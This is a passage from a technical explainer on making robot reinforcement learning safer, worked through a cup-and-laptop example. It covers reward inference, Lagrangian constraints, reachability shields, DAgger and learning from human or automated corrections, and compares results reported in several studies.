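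To make this exact, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers are more likely to write a reward the better it works in training. If r is the reward they wrote and r* is what they truly want, then

$$P(r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, J^*(r)\big)$$

Here J*(r) is the average return, measured by r*, of the behaviour that r produces in training, and β represents how good the designers are at writing rewards. The robot uses this to calculate which true goals are plausible, then picks the plan that does best in the worst case among them. In small simulated grids, robots that planned this way entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally.

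The cup example shows why this helps less in a fixed environment. Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that the designers don't mind spills and that each spill should reduce the reward by 100. The designers could have written either the original reward, which leads to the short route, or one with a penalty, which leads to the long route. If there was no laptop in training, both rewards would have worked equally well, so the robot learns nothing about spills. When a laptop appears later, the short route could be worth as little as 4.0, while the long route is worth at least 8.3, so the cautious robot takes the long route.

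But in the fixed environment, the laptop was there all along. Designers who cared about spills would probably have noticed that the original reward led to the short route, and written the other one. With β = 1, the probability that they would still write the original reward is 1.3% if they mind spills and 65% if they don't. The robot therefore assigns a 98% probability to their not minding, and carries the cup past the laptop. The harm occurs because the method assumes that designers have checked how their reward works in training, when nobody had checked this one well enough.

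Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A robot that avoids whatever is unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Their calculations use rewards that are simple weighted sums. They also assume that designers make random errors, but real designers may all overlook the same thing. They expect that letting the robot ask the designers follow-up questions would help.

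Assisted reward design involves designers more directly. Booth and colleagues describe a tool by He and Dragan (2021) that searches for environments where the current reward encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer, who can then revise the reward. When the environment is fixed, a similar tool could search the permitted starting positions instead. For the cup, showing the designers both routes with their returns and spill rates would be enough, since they would see at once that the wrong route has the higher return.

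## Limiting harm with a constraint instead of a penalty

To use a penalty, engineers must decide how much reward to subtract for each kind of harm, and few could say whether to subtract 20 units or 5,000 for a wet laptop. With a constraint, they instead state how much harm they would accept, such as one spill in a hundred deliveries, and training works out the size of the penalty. The limit is easier to choose, but the search for the right penalty can be unstable.

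### The constrained problem

Constrained training keeps two totals for each run. One is the return, as before. The other is the harm, which papers usually call the cost, and which in the cup example is the number of spills. Let R(π) be the expected return of a policy π and C(π) its expected harm. The engineers choose a limit d, and training looks for

$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

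The reward for the cup can go back to its original form, without the spill penalty. The short route then returns 9.0 with 0.05 spills per run, and the long route returns 8.4 with 0.001. Suppose the engineers set d to 0.01. This is looser than the one spill in a thousand the designers would accept, but the engineers might choose it because it takes fewer test runs to check.

The short route alone breaks this limit, and the long route stays well inside it. A policy can also choose between them at random. If it takes the short route on a share p of its runs, then

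$$C = 0.05p + 0.001(1-p) \le 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le \frac{0.009}{0.049} \approx 0.184$$

Each run on the short route earns 0.6 more, so the best policy uses the whole allowance. It carries the cup past the laptop on about 18% of runs, and its average return is 8.51. In 1,000 deliveries, about 184 go past the laptop and cause nine spills, while the other 816 cause about one.

### From a limit to a price

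Reinforcement learning can raise an expected total, but it has no direct way to obey a limit. The usual solution is to charge the policy for harm above the limit, at a price λ (lambda) that cannot be negative:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big)$$

This expression is the Lagrangian, and λ is the multiplier. For any fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so training on L is the same as training with a penalty weight of λ. The constrained method differs from the penalty method in how it chooses λ.

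Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach at a given λ. A policy within the limit has C − d of zero or less, so its L is at least as high as its return. It follows that g(λ) is never below the best return available within the limit, and the λ that makes g smallest gives the closest estimate of that return. In the cup example,

$$L_{\text{short}} = 9.0 - 0.04\lambda, \qquad L_{\text{long}} = 8.4 + 0.009\lambda$$

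The first falls as λ grows and the second rises. They meet at λ = 0.6/0.049, or about 12.2, where both equal 8.51, which is also the return of the 18% mixture. A perfect learner has no reason to prefer either route at that value. It would always take the short route if λ were lower, always take the long route if λ were between 12.2 and 8,400, and stand still if λ were higher than that.

To approach this price gradually, training moves λ in the direction that lowers L. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(C − d), so the update is

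$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(C(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

where η (eta) is the step size. The price rises while there is too much harm and falls while there is room to spare. Training then updates the policy at the new price and repeats the cycle. PPO-Lagrangian, the standard method in most comparisons, combines this rule with PPO.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

Suppose η = 50 and a perfect learner changes route at once. When λ is 0, the arm takes the short route. Harm then exceeds the limit by 0.04, so λ rises by 2 per update. After seven updates, λ reaches 14 and the arm switches to the long route. Harm is now 0.009 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.45 per update until it drops below 12.2 and the arm switches back.

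Over many updates, the arm takes the short route about 18% of the time, so the average spill rate over training meets the limit. But each individual policy takes the same route, short or long, on every run. If engineers stop training when the current policy takes the short route, they get an arm that spills five times as often as the limit allows.

Real policies respond more slowly. If the arm needs five more updates to change route after λ passes 12.2, λ reaches 24 before the arm leaves the short route, then falls to 9.6 before the arm returns to it. The multiplier adds up past excesses, so it is still high after the policy has met the limit. A smaller step size reduces the swings, but with η = 5 the multiplier would need 62 updates to pass 12.2, and the arm would keep spilling in the meantime. The measurements are also noisy, so a small batch of deliveries by the short route may contain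 no spills by chance, and λ then falls even though the policy is far over the limit.

Overshooting is sometimes useful. In the earlier example of an arm stuck on the short route, a slight detour scored better than the short route only at a penalty weight above 40. A fixed weight of 20 would leave the arm on that route permanently, but a multiplier keeps rising as long as the spills continue, and passes 40 after 21 updates.

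The multiplier can also recover after setting a penalty that is too high for an arm that is still learning. An arm that spills on half of its long-route deliveries raises λ from 0 to 24.5 in one update, and standing still then earns more reward than carrying the cup. Because a motionless arm does no harm, λ then falls by 0.5 per update, and after 16 updates carrying the cup earns more again. The lower penalty helps only if the arm still tries moving now and then.

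### Limits on averages, worst outcomes and dangerous states

The 18% mixture stays within its limit even though each of those runs has a 5% chance of a spill. A limit on average harm permits some dangerous runs as long as enough safe ones offset them. That may be acceptable when the harm is a damaged laptop, but it is a poor rule when the harm is an injury.

Tightening the limit to d = 0.001 solves this, because the best policy then takes the long route every time. With d = 0.0005, even the long route is too risky to take every time, so the arm stands still on half its runs, and λ settles at 8,400. With d = 0, the arm never moves.

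The finished policy may also break a limit that the training policy met. Suppose d is 0.04, so the best mixture takes the short route on 80% of runs. If the finished arm always takes its most likely action, as is common, it takes the short route every time and spills on 5% of runs.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports a test in which the average cost itself exceeded the limit. They used PPO-Lagrangian to train simulated cars with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. In the densest traffic setting, ten trained policies drove 500 test episodes on scenarios from the training pool. The cost exceeded 25 in 39.2% of episodes and 100 in 31.6%. Since costs cannot be negative, the episodes above 100 alone put the average above 31.6. These tests also used the policies' most likely actions, which may partly explain the result.

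Engineers can limit the worst outcomes instead. A common measure, conditional value at risk, is the average harm over a chosen percentage of the worst runs, such as the worst 5%. Suppose one policy does 10 euros of damage on every run, and another ruins a 1,000-euro laptop on one run in a hundred and does no damage on the others. Both average 10 euros per run, but over the worst 5% of runs the first policy averages 10 euros and the second averages 200. Limiting the average over those worst runs to 50 euros would rule out only the second policy.

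Limiting the average harm in the worst 5% of runs, instead of in all runs, changes little when the harm either happens or doesn't. If 1% of runs have a spill, then a fifth of the worst 5% do, so a limit of 0.2 on the worst 5% is equivalent to a limit of 0.01 on all runs. The average over the worst 5% also takes more runs to measure, because only one run in twenty counts towards it.

A stricter approach is to keep the robot out of states from which it can no longer avoid harm. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, do this with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. It starts from a safety margin ℓ(x), which is negative when state x is unsafe. For the cup, the margin could be its distance from the laptop minus 30 cm. The value of a state is then

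$$V(x) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \gamma^t\, \ell(x_t), \qquad x_0 = x$$

The value of a state is the smallest margin during the rest of the run if the robot does the best it can from there, with later margins discounted. Suppose the cup is 10 cm outside the forbidden zone but moving towards it so fast that the arm needs 15 cm to stop. The margin is still 10 cm, but without discounting the value is −5 cm, so the state already counts as dangerous.

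This kind of limit rules out the short route on every run, because that route passes within 30 cm of the laptop. The arm must then take the long route, whose return of 8.4 is only 0.11 below the mixture's. The limit doesn't remove the long route's 0.1% chance of a spill, because those spills start outside the zone.

### Reducing the lag

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a temporary surcharge to the multiplier whenever harm is over the limit:

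$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\, C - d)}{\lVert \nabla C \rVert^2}$$

The denominator measures how steeply harm changes as training changes the network's parameters, and includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Where harm changes steeply, a small correction is enough and a large one would overshoot. With harm 0.04 over the limit and α = 0.5, the surcharge is 0.02 at a slope of 1 and 2 at a slope of 0.1. The surcharge disappears once the policy is within the limit, so the best policy for the cup is still the 18% mixture.

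Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with PPO-Lagrangian on nine simulated tasks in which robots had to avoid hazards or stay below a set speed, using five seeds per task and a cost limit of 25. Over the last 100 rounds of training, the average cost under PPO-Lagrangian was above the limit on four tasks, mostly by a small amount, while under CSPO it was below the limit on all nine. When the cost exceeded the limit, CSPO also brought it back sooner than PPO-Lagrangian on every task. For a four-legged robot called Ant, this took an average of 5.2 rounds with CSPO and 14.0 with PPO-Lagrangian. An older method with a simpler quadratic penalty was faster than CSPO on three tasks, including the one with Ant.

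Quicker recovery did not always mean exceeding the limit less often. On Ant, CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian each exceeded it about 122 times, and on a button-reaching task CSPO exceeded it 104 times, compared with 83 for PPO-Lagrangian.

Belouadah and colleagues also tested how sensitive the two methods are to their settings. PPO-Lagrangian often became too cautious when the multiplier started high, and it could exceed the limit for long periods or oscillate when the multiplier started low. CSPO reached similar results from any starting value between 0.001 and 0.05, though at 0.1 it too became overcautious and earned less reward. Changing the multiplier's step size mostly affected the course of CSPO's training and had little effect on its final performance. CSPO still needs tuning because it adds a new setting, α. The main results used an α of 0.85 for walking and running tasks and 0.3 for navigation.

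Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, add a quadratic penalty for harm above the limit. They also let the multiplier respond to the latest change in harm, which they call momentum:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(C_k - d) + \kappa\,(C_k - C_{k-1})\big)$$

When the arm switches from the short route to the long one, harm drops by 0.049. With κ = 100, this immediately lowers λ by an extra 4.9, about as much as eleven ordinary updates would.

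The hardest simulated test used a four-legged ANYmal-C robot with limits on the position, speed and torque of its joints. Torque could exceed 75 newton metres, a little under the joints' physical maximum of 80, at most 5 times in 100,000 samples. Ordinary PPO had 14 violations, PPO-Lagrangian had 4.3 and PPO-EAL with momentum had 3.6. The last two also met the position and speed limits. PPO-Lagrangian's reward was less than half a percent below ordinary PPO's, and PPO-EAL's was slightly above it.

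### Uneven results between seeds

The ANYmal figures come from one seed, and Ding and colleagues then tried four more. Without momentum, only the original seed met the torque limit over the last 100 training steps. With momentum, the five policies had 3.6, 6.9, 3.6, 5.9 and 1.0 violations per 100,000 samples. Their average of 4.2 is within the limit, which Ding and colleagues count as a success, but two of the five policies exceed the limit. An engineer installs only one policy on the robot, so an average within the limit doesn't ensure that the robot will stay within it.

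In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) report a much wider spread. They trained policies to balance simulated machines, including a pendulum that was not supposed to tilt more than 8.6 degrees. The constrained version allowed predicted violations on 1% of steps. At the end of training, the pendulum exceeded that angle on an average of 43.49% of steps across three seeds. The standard deviation was 48.55 percentage points, so the highest and lowest seeds must differ by at least 84 points.

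Using the policy saved at the point in training with the highest reward reduced the average to 7.95%, a large improvement but still too high. On a simulated drone with more complex motion, a constrained policy trained with a different algorithm had no violations, though that test used only one seed.

Haroon and colleagues used constrained training only as a baseline. Their own method works outside the policy and overrides its dangerous commands. They report one step size for the multiplier, 0.01, so more tuning might have helped. Still, an engineer who trained one policy with these settings could have got one that controlled the pendulum well or one that did very badly.

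### Penalties and multipliers on the same task

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* makes a rare direct comparison by testing a range of fixed penalties and multiplier settings on the same two maps. A simulated car drives through a grid of streets and earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, discounted by the length of the trip. On the larger map, pedestrians block the shortest route half the time, and the safe alternative is a long detour.

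With each of six fixed penalties, from 0.1 to 1.0 per violation, the car never learned to reach the goal on this map and broke the rules about 140 to 147 times during training. The results for the multiplier depended on its settings. Each cell below gives the final return, then the total number of violations during training. A return of about 0.6 means that the car reliably reached its goal.

| Limit d | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.02 | Step size 0.05 | Step size 0.15 |
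|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 / 817 | 0.405 / 638 | 0.203 / 370 | 0 / 206 |
| 0.05 | 0.608 / 828 | 0.602 / 773 | 0.094 / 339 | 0 / 211 |
| 0.15 | 0.609 / 864 | 0.408 / 593 | 0.101 / 329 | 0 / 270 |
| 0.3 | 0.610 / 835 | 0.606 / 832 | 0.402 / 481 | 0.164 / 350 |

The step size, which is supposed to affect only the search, mattered far more than the limit. In the first column, raising the limit from 0 to 0.3 changed almost nothing. In the second row, the car reached its goal with a step size of 0.02 but mostly failed to with 0.05. A likely reason is that a slowly rising penalty gives the car time to learn the way to its goal before violations are penalised heavily, much as the clumsy cup-carrying arm needed a low penalty at first.

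The violation counts cover all of training, and a car that never gets far has fewer chances to hit anyone, so the counts do not mean that the multiplier produced more dangerous cars. They also don't show how safe the finished policies were. With three seeds per multiplier setting and five per penalty, small differences mean little.

On the smaller map, every setting of both methods worked reasonably well. Training with the multiplier produced 77 to 95 violations, and training with fixed penalties produced 94 to 112, with similar returns. So the multiplier's clearest advantage was on the task where a fixed penalty stopped the car from learning, and even there only about half of the settings gave good or partial results.

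### Constraints for vision-language-action models

Engineers can apply the same approach when fine-tuning a large pretrained policy. SafeVLA, which Borong Zhang and others introduced in 2025, does this with PPO-Lagrangian. The hazards it covers in simulated homes include getting stuck in corners, blind spots, fragile objects and dangerous equipment.

ShieldVLA switches between improving task reward and improving safety, instead of weighing the two with a single penalty. During fine-tuning, a separate network, the safety critic, estimates the value V for what the robot sees and the action it is about to take. If V indicates that the robot can stay safe, the update improves only the task reward. Otherwise, the update only pushes the action towards higher safety. The strength of this push rises and falls with measured harm, like a multiplier. The finished policy runs without the critic.

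The critic needs a safety margin for every camera image, and labelling these by hand would be tedious. Tayal and Nambi instead use a vision-language model to score each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. They then calibrate the weighted total of these scores against one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

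The methods were compared on five simulated tasks with 200 test episodes each. The car-steering task used a small network instead of a full vision-language-action model. Below, success means completing the task safely, and harm means the average total harm per episode.

| Task | Fine-tuned without a constraint | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car | 8%, harm 45.7 | 22%, harm 2.66 | 32%, harm 1.30 |
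| Driving a small wheeled robot | 30%, harm 22.2 | 34%, harm 14.6 | 54%, harm 6.90 |
| Finding a place in a home | 45%, harm 13.2 | 59%, harm 1.82 | 68%, harm 1.44 |
| Fetching an object in a home | 15%, harm 14.1 | 34%, harm 8.98 | 49%, harm 5.50 |
| Reaching past an obstacle with an arm | 10%, harm 45.0 | 34%, harm 13.4 | 45%, harm 3.50 |

SafeVLA's constraint reduced harm on every task, by 34% to 94%. Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA reduces harm by a further 57% on average and raises the success rate by 0.13. The table supports the success figure, but it gives an average harm reduction of about 47% across the five tasks, or 55% when calculated from total harm. That is still a substantial improvement, but even ShieldVLA completed only 32% to 68% of runs safely.

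To test the gate separately, Tayal and Nambi kept the critic and used it with an ordinary multiplier on the wheeled robot. Harm was 7.80 and success 33%, compared with 6.90 and 54% with the gate. SafeVLA had 14.6 and 34% on the same task. Most of the reduction in harm therefore seems to come from the critic and its scores, and the gain in success from the gate. This fits the purpose of the gate, which is to keep caution from reducing success where there is no danger, but the evidence comes from a single task.

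### The case for and against constraints

The best argument for a constraint is that a limit is easier to specify than the size of a penalty. Engineers can base a torque limit on what the joints can bear, without deciding how many extra metres of walking would justify an extra newton metre of torque. A limit also keeps its meaning when other conditions change. In the earlier example, when the arm moved at half speed, a penalty of 20 per spill no longer made the long route best. If the spill rate were instead limited to 0.01 and the policy retrained at the new speed, the multiplier would settle at about 24.5 instead of 12.2, and the permitted spill rate would stay the same.

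But someone still has to define and measure harm, just as for a penalty, and the choice of measure affects the results. When Tayal and Nambi replaced their graded safety scores with a plain record of collisions, the arm's success at reaching past the obstacle fell from 45% to 25%, though its harm fell from 3.50 to 1.20. On the fetching task, the same change raised success from 49% to 60% but increased harm.

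A robot can also meet a limit by doing very little. On a simulated racetrack, Tetteh and Fleming found that policies with lower costs had mostly just driven a shorter distance, and none completed the first stage.

Meeting a limit in training also doesn't guarantee meeting it in use, because the multiplier no longer raises the penalty if harm increases. When Tayal and Nambi changed the colours in the wheeled robot's surroundings, SafeVLA's harm rose from 14.6 to 22.6, while ShieldVLA's rose from 6.9 to 7.8. Ding and colleagues had a similar problem when they moved a gear-assembly policy from simulation to a real arm. The training constraint allowed contact forces above 15 newtons on fewer than 0.2% of samples. On the real arm, successful runs with the momentum version still peaked at 21.5 newtons on average, though this was far below the 53.4 newtons under ordinary PPO. Brief peaks don't necessarily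 break a limit on the share of samples, but they show that the constraint did not keep every contact below 15 newtons.

Neither of those environments was fixed. Even in a fixed environment, constrained training tends to produce policies that do as much harm as the limit allows. A policy that spills on exactly 1% of runs meets a limit of 0.01, but it has only a 5% chance of passing the earlier test of 299 clean runs. A policy trained to a limit of 0.001 would usually pass. Engineers should therefore train to a stricter limit than the one they intend to prove.

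## Additional training with practice and human corrections

When a policy misbehaves, engineers often give it more training. They can do this in three ways, which fix different problems. They can continue the original training with the same reward or the same recordings. They can make the robot practise the situations that go wrong, for instance by starting runs with the cup already tilted. Or a person can watch the robot, step in when it is about to make a mistake, and show it what to do instead.

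| Cause of the unsafe behaviour | Continuing as before | Practising what goes wrong | Human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward leaves out the harm | Can make it worse | Can make it worse, unless the reward now counts the harm | Help if people step in because of the harm |
| Training stopped at a poor solution | Helps if the return was still rising | Often helps | Can help by showing the better route |
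| The demonstrations contain bad moments | No help | Helps if there is a reward that counts the harm | Help gradually |
| The robot cannot perceive what matters | No help if the sensors miss it | Helps only if the sensors pick it up | Help only if the sensors pick it up |
| Small errors lead to unfamiliar states | Little help | Helps | Help |

### When practice makes harm more frequent

Suppose a policy takes the short route past the laptop on a share p of its deliveries and the long route on the rest, and the reward ignores spills. Its average return R is 8.4 + 0.6p. If a single internal number θ sets the share, through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the return changes with θ at the rate

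$$\frac{dR}{d\theta} = 0.6\,p\,(1-p)$$

This is positive as long as the policy sometimes takes each route, so further training pushes p up. A policy that starts with p = 0.2 spills on 1.08% of deliveries. With a step size of 1, it reaches p = 0.9 after about 33 updates and then spills on 4.51% of deliveries. Meanwhile, the return climbs from 8.52 to 8.94, so anyone watching the learning curve would think training was going well.

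Practice can also change a policy quickly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained real robot arms on four fast-moving tasks, such as balancing a ball on a plate. A large pretrained model generated movements, a small network adjusted them using the latest camera image, and the reward depended only on success. With at most ten minutes of robot data per task, average success rose from 12.5 to 29 out of 30 runs. The study measured only task success, so it doesn't show whether the arms became gentler or rougher. If a reward doesn't account for a harm, ten minutes of practice may be enough for a policy to learn a harmful shortcut and use it regularly.

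*SafeDojo* (2026) provides more direct evidence because its tests recorded contact separately from success. Real robot arms did five tabletop tasks, such as putting bread in a toaster, with a box in the way. The starting policy had learned from collision-free demonstrations. One of five methods then trained it further through practice. PPO, WMPO and WoVR rewarded only success, while SafeVLA and SafeDojo set a limit on contact.

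| Policy | Completed runs, out of 50 | Completed without touching the box | Completed but touched the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| PPO | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| WMPO | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| WoVR | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| SafeVLA | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| SafeDojo | 38 | 35 | 3 |

The three policies that practised for success alone completed more jobs, but touched the box in most of their completed runs. The table may exaggerate the increase in contact, because it leaves out failed runs, and the starting policy may have hit the box in many of its 40 failures. In simulation, the researchers counted contact in every run. On the obstacle layouts used in training, the starting policy avoided contact in 64% of runs on average, and the three success-only policies did no better, at 60% to 64%. SafeVLA and SafeDojo avoided contact in 71% and 73% of runs.

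### DAgger

Imitation learning has a different problem with extra training, because more recordings of good runs contain few examples of how to recover from a bad moment. Ross and colleagues addressed this with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the missing examples in five steps:

1. A person demonstrates the task, and the engineers train a policy to copy the recordings.
2. The policy controls the robot, and a program records every state it reaches, including those that result from its own mistakes.
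3. For each of these states, the person gives the action they would have taken.
4. The engineers add these examples to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for several rounds and keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

In the cup example, the first policy sometimes tilts the cup and hasn't learned what to do next. The person labels those states with the wrist movement that sets the cup upright. The second policy has learned this movement, so it gets further and makes other mistakes, which the person labels in the next round.

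DAgger reduces compounding error because it trains the policy on the states that the policy itself visits. The extra cost of a run can then grow in proportion to its length T, rather than to T². In the proof, each new policy is the one that best fits all the data so far. If the policies keep making new errors, those errors enter the data, and later policies learn to avoid them. Over many rounds, the average error of these policies, each measured on its own runs, approaches the error ε_N of the best single policy for the whole collection. At least one of them must do as well as the average, so for that policy

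$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

The symbols are the same as in the earlier bounds, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost. The last term does not grow with T. DAgger helps most when mistakes are easy to correct, because u is then small.

The guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. With u = 5 and T = 100, that is on the order of 500 rounds, far more than most engineers would run. It also assumes a kind of loss function that neural networks generally don't have.

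In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game where the track floats in space. With ordinary imitation, extra laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar. With DAgger, which added one lap per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. The falls were a kind of accident, but they were harmless because the game put the kart back on the track each time.

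DAgger is less effective against bad demonstrations, because it keeps them in the training data. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 recordings take the short route. Suppose each round of DAgger adds 100 examples in which the person chooses the long route. After one round, 15% of the examples take the short route, and a policy that took it equally often would spill on 0.84% of deliveries. After nine rounds, such a policy would still spill on 0.25%, more than twice the designers' limit. If the engineers can identify the 30 risky recordings, deleting them is quicker.

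### Corrections that disagree

In the original form of DAgger, the robot makes its mistakes and a person labels what it should have done. With real robots, people more often take over the controls, so their correction also prevents the failure. But people don't correct the same mistake the same way every time. They may turn one joint almost identically each time but move another quite differently because that second joint's exact position hardly matters.

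Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, make use of this difference. They start with a large vision-language-action model that they have fine-tuned on the task and then frozen. A small network, the residual policy, adjusts the model's proposed actions. A second network learns from takeovers to predict how a person would correct each proposal, and how much such corrections vary along each dimension of the action. Reinforcement learning then trains the residual policy to increase the return while staying close to the predicted correction:

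$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{(a_j - h_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2} \le 0.3$$

Here a_j is the policy's action in dimension j, h_j is the predicted human action, σ_j is the predicted spread of the corrections and D is the number of dimensions. Suppose the policy's action differs from the predicted human action by 0.1 at each of two joints, and the predicted spreads are 0.1 and 0.3. The two terms are 1 and 0.11, so ρ is 0.56, which is over the limit. Halving the difference at the first joint lowers ρ to 0.18. In the phone-charging task, the spread of real corrections varied about threefold between joints.

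A multiplier enforces this limit, as in constrained training. However, the limit is on disagreement with people, so it reduces harm only if their corrections do.

Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with two other ways of improving the same frozen model. RLT also learns from takeovers, but treats all dimensions of a correction alike. DSRL uses no takeovers and steers the model by choosing the random noise that the model turns into actions. The table shows success rates over 60 test runs per task, with the last task run in simulation.

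| Task | Before practice | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl on a plate | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

Zhao and colleagues also tried DAgger on the charging task, where it lowered the success rate from 90% to 63.3%. They attribute the drop to copying corrections directly. RLT recovered to 96.7% with about three times as much practice, so its earlier poor result on this task was due to too little practice.

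These figures measure only task success, and for the charger and the cloth they cover only the final, delicate phase. Even 60 successes in 60 trials are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 5%. The operators took over when the robot was about to fail in a way it could not recover from. Under that rule, an operator might never interrupt a cup delivery that passed close to the laptop, since 95% of those deliveries finish without a spill. To teach the long route, the engineers would have to tell operators to step in when the cup approaches the laptop, even if nothing seems wrong.

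### Corrections without a person

Takeovers require someone to watch every run, so other researchers have automated them. In *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement*, Rui, Wang and colleagues (2026) first teach the robot short skills, such as picking up a cube or closing a drawer. While the main policy runs, a learned detector monitors for signs of an approaching failure. When it detects one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, chooses a skill to repair the situation and checks whether the repair worked. If it didn't, the robot retries it, up to three times per run.

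The method adds only the accepted repairs to the training data, and only if the robot then completed the task. It leaves out the actions that led to the problem, because training on the whole run would teach the policy to repeat them.

In a task that involved opening a drawer, putting a roll of tape inside and closing it, the policy initially succeeded in none of 20 test runs. After one round of training it succeeded in 7, and its best later result was 12. Extra human demonstrations of the same total length as the repairs led to 10 successes, so the advantage over demonstrations was small. The advantage was larger in making coffee, where the policy completed 71% of the steps on average, compared with 46% after extra demonstrations. Rui and colleagues ran each method only once per task and reported the best of its last three evaluations, which probably overstates the performance of all the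 policies that kept training.

They measured only success or progress, and so does the filter. If the arm spilled water on the laptop, then set the cup upright and delivered it, the AI model could accept the repair, and the method would then keep it. The completion check was also wrong in 5% to 10% of cases. Engineers could make the filter safer by rejecting any run in which a sensor or a person detected damage.

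*RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) moves the repairs into simulation. An AI agent running on GPT-6 Astra looks for recurring failures. For each kind, it writes one program to detect the failure in recorded runs and another to recover from it. The agent must test the recovery program on failures it did not use while writing it, and the program must succeed in at least 70% of them. The simulator then recreates each failure with small changes, such as a different arm position, and the program recovers from those versions too. Successful recoveries become training data, and half of each training mixture comes from the original demonstrations so that the policy does not forget its earlier skills.

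After two rounds, the average success rate rose from 79% to 93% on 50 two-armed tasks, from 79% to 91% on ten kitchen tasks, and from 23% to 34% on six long household tasks. On the two-armed tasks, the policies recovered by themselves from 54% of targeted failures after the first round, up from 18%.

The consistency of the corrections mattered here as well. On a litter-picking task, the starting policy met 63% of the goals. Training on a separate recovery that the agent devised for every failure lowered this to 27%. Using one shared program for each kind of failure instead, along with the recreated variations, raised it to 84%. The programs also go out of date as the policy changes. Before the second round, the old detectors correctly classified only 54% to 72% of the new failures, down from at least 94%. Their accuracy improved after the agent revised them.

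Qi and colleagues worked only in simulation. They measured task success and the share of goals met, so a recovery that broke a plate could still count as a success.

### Practice that does damage

Training a robot on failures requires causing some of them. In the cup example, the engineers could use a broken laptop in place of a working one, but many hazards have no cheap substitute.

Human takeover prevents only some of the damage, because a robot that receives 30 commands a second receives 15 in the half second a person may need to react. Takeovers can also keep harm from being counted in the reward that a reinforcement learning policy is trained on. Suppose each spill subtracts 20 from the return, and an operator prevents nine out of ten spills without affecting the delivery. The short route then spills on 0.5% of practice runs and returns 8.9 on average, while the long route returns 8.4.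 The policy therefore learns to take the short route, and it spills on the laptop when no operator is there to step in. If the engineers also subtract 20 for each takeover, the short route's average return falls back to 8.0 and the policy learns to take the long route.

In simulation, the robot can spill as often as necessary, but only if the simulator models spills. If it treats the water as a solid block fixed inside the cup, the arm can jerk the cup without spilling. RoboCoEvo's programs also read the exact positions of all relevant objects from the simulator, and these are not available in a real kitchen. The finished policy also faces a different environment on a real robot than the one it trained in.

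A third option is to practise inside a learned video model, so that the real arm does not have to hit anything. The model predicts what the camera would see if the robot made a given movement. In SafeDojo, it predicts eight frames at a time. One network scores the frames for progress on the task, and another estimates the probability of contact from the model's internal state and the planned movement. Training then raises the progress score while a multiplier limits the predicted contact.

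The video model still has to learn what collisions look like. The researchers used 1,500 simulated runs for each group of four tasks, half of them with collisions. They added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task for the real arms.

Each prediction also builds on the previous one, so errors can accumulate over the 25 predictions in a 200-step run. The contact labels are only yes or no, so the model cannot distinguish a light touch from a hard blow. On one simulated task, the average predicted contact score was 0.101, under the limit of 0.2, but the policy touched the obstacle in 28% of test runs. The score averages the 16 riskiest steps of an imagined run, so the two figures measure different things, but a policy can meet the limit in imagined runs and still touch the obstacle often in test runs.

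In the cup example, a video model trained only on deliveries without spills would probably not predict spills. The engineers would need recordings of spills, perhaps made in a simulator or with a dummy laptop, before the arm could learn to avoid them by practising in the model.

### What the extra training costs

| Study | Where the policy practised | Human work | Robot or computer time | What the tests measured |
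|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Real robot | Demonstrations and some resets | Up to 10 minutes of robot data per task | Success |
| BEE | Real robot, plus one simulated task | Watching every run, and controlling 12% to 65% of steps on real tasks | 90 runs per real task | Success |
| Skill-Space Shooting | Real robot | Teaching the skills and resetting the scene | 21 to 81 runs per round, for four or six rounds | Success or progress |
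| RoboCoEvo | Simulator | None for the recovery data | 36 hours of graphics-processor time for one task's data | Success and goals met |
| SafeDojo | Learned video model | 50 demonstrations per real task | 20 to 100 policy updates | Success and contact |

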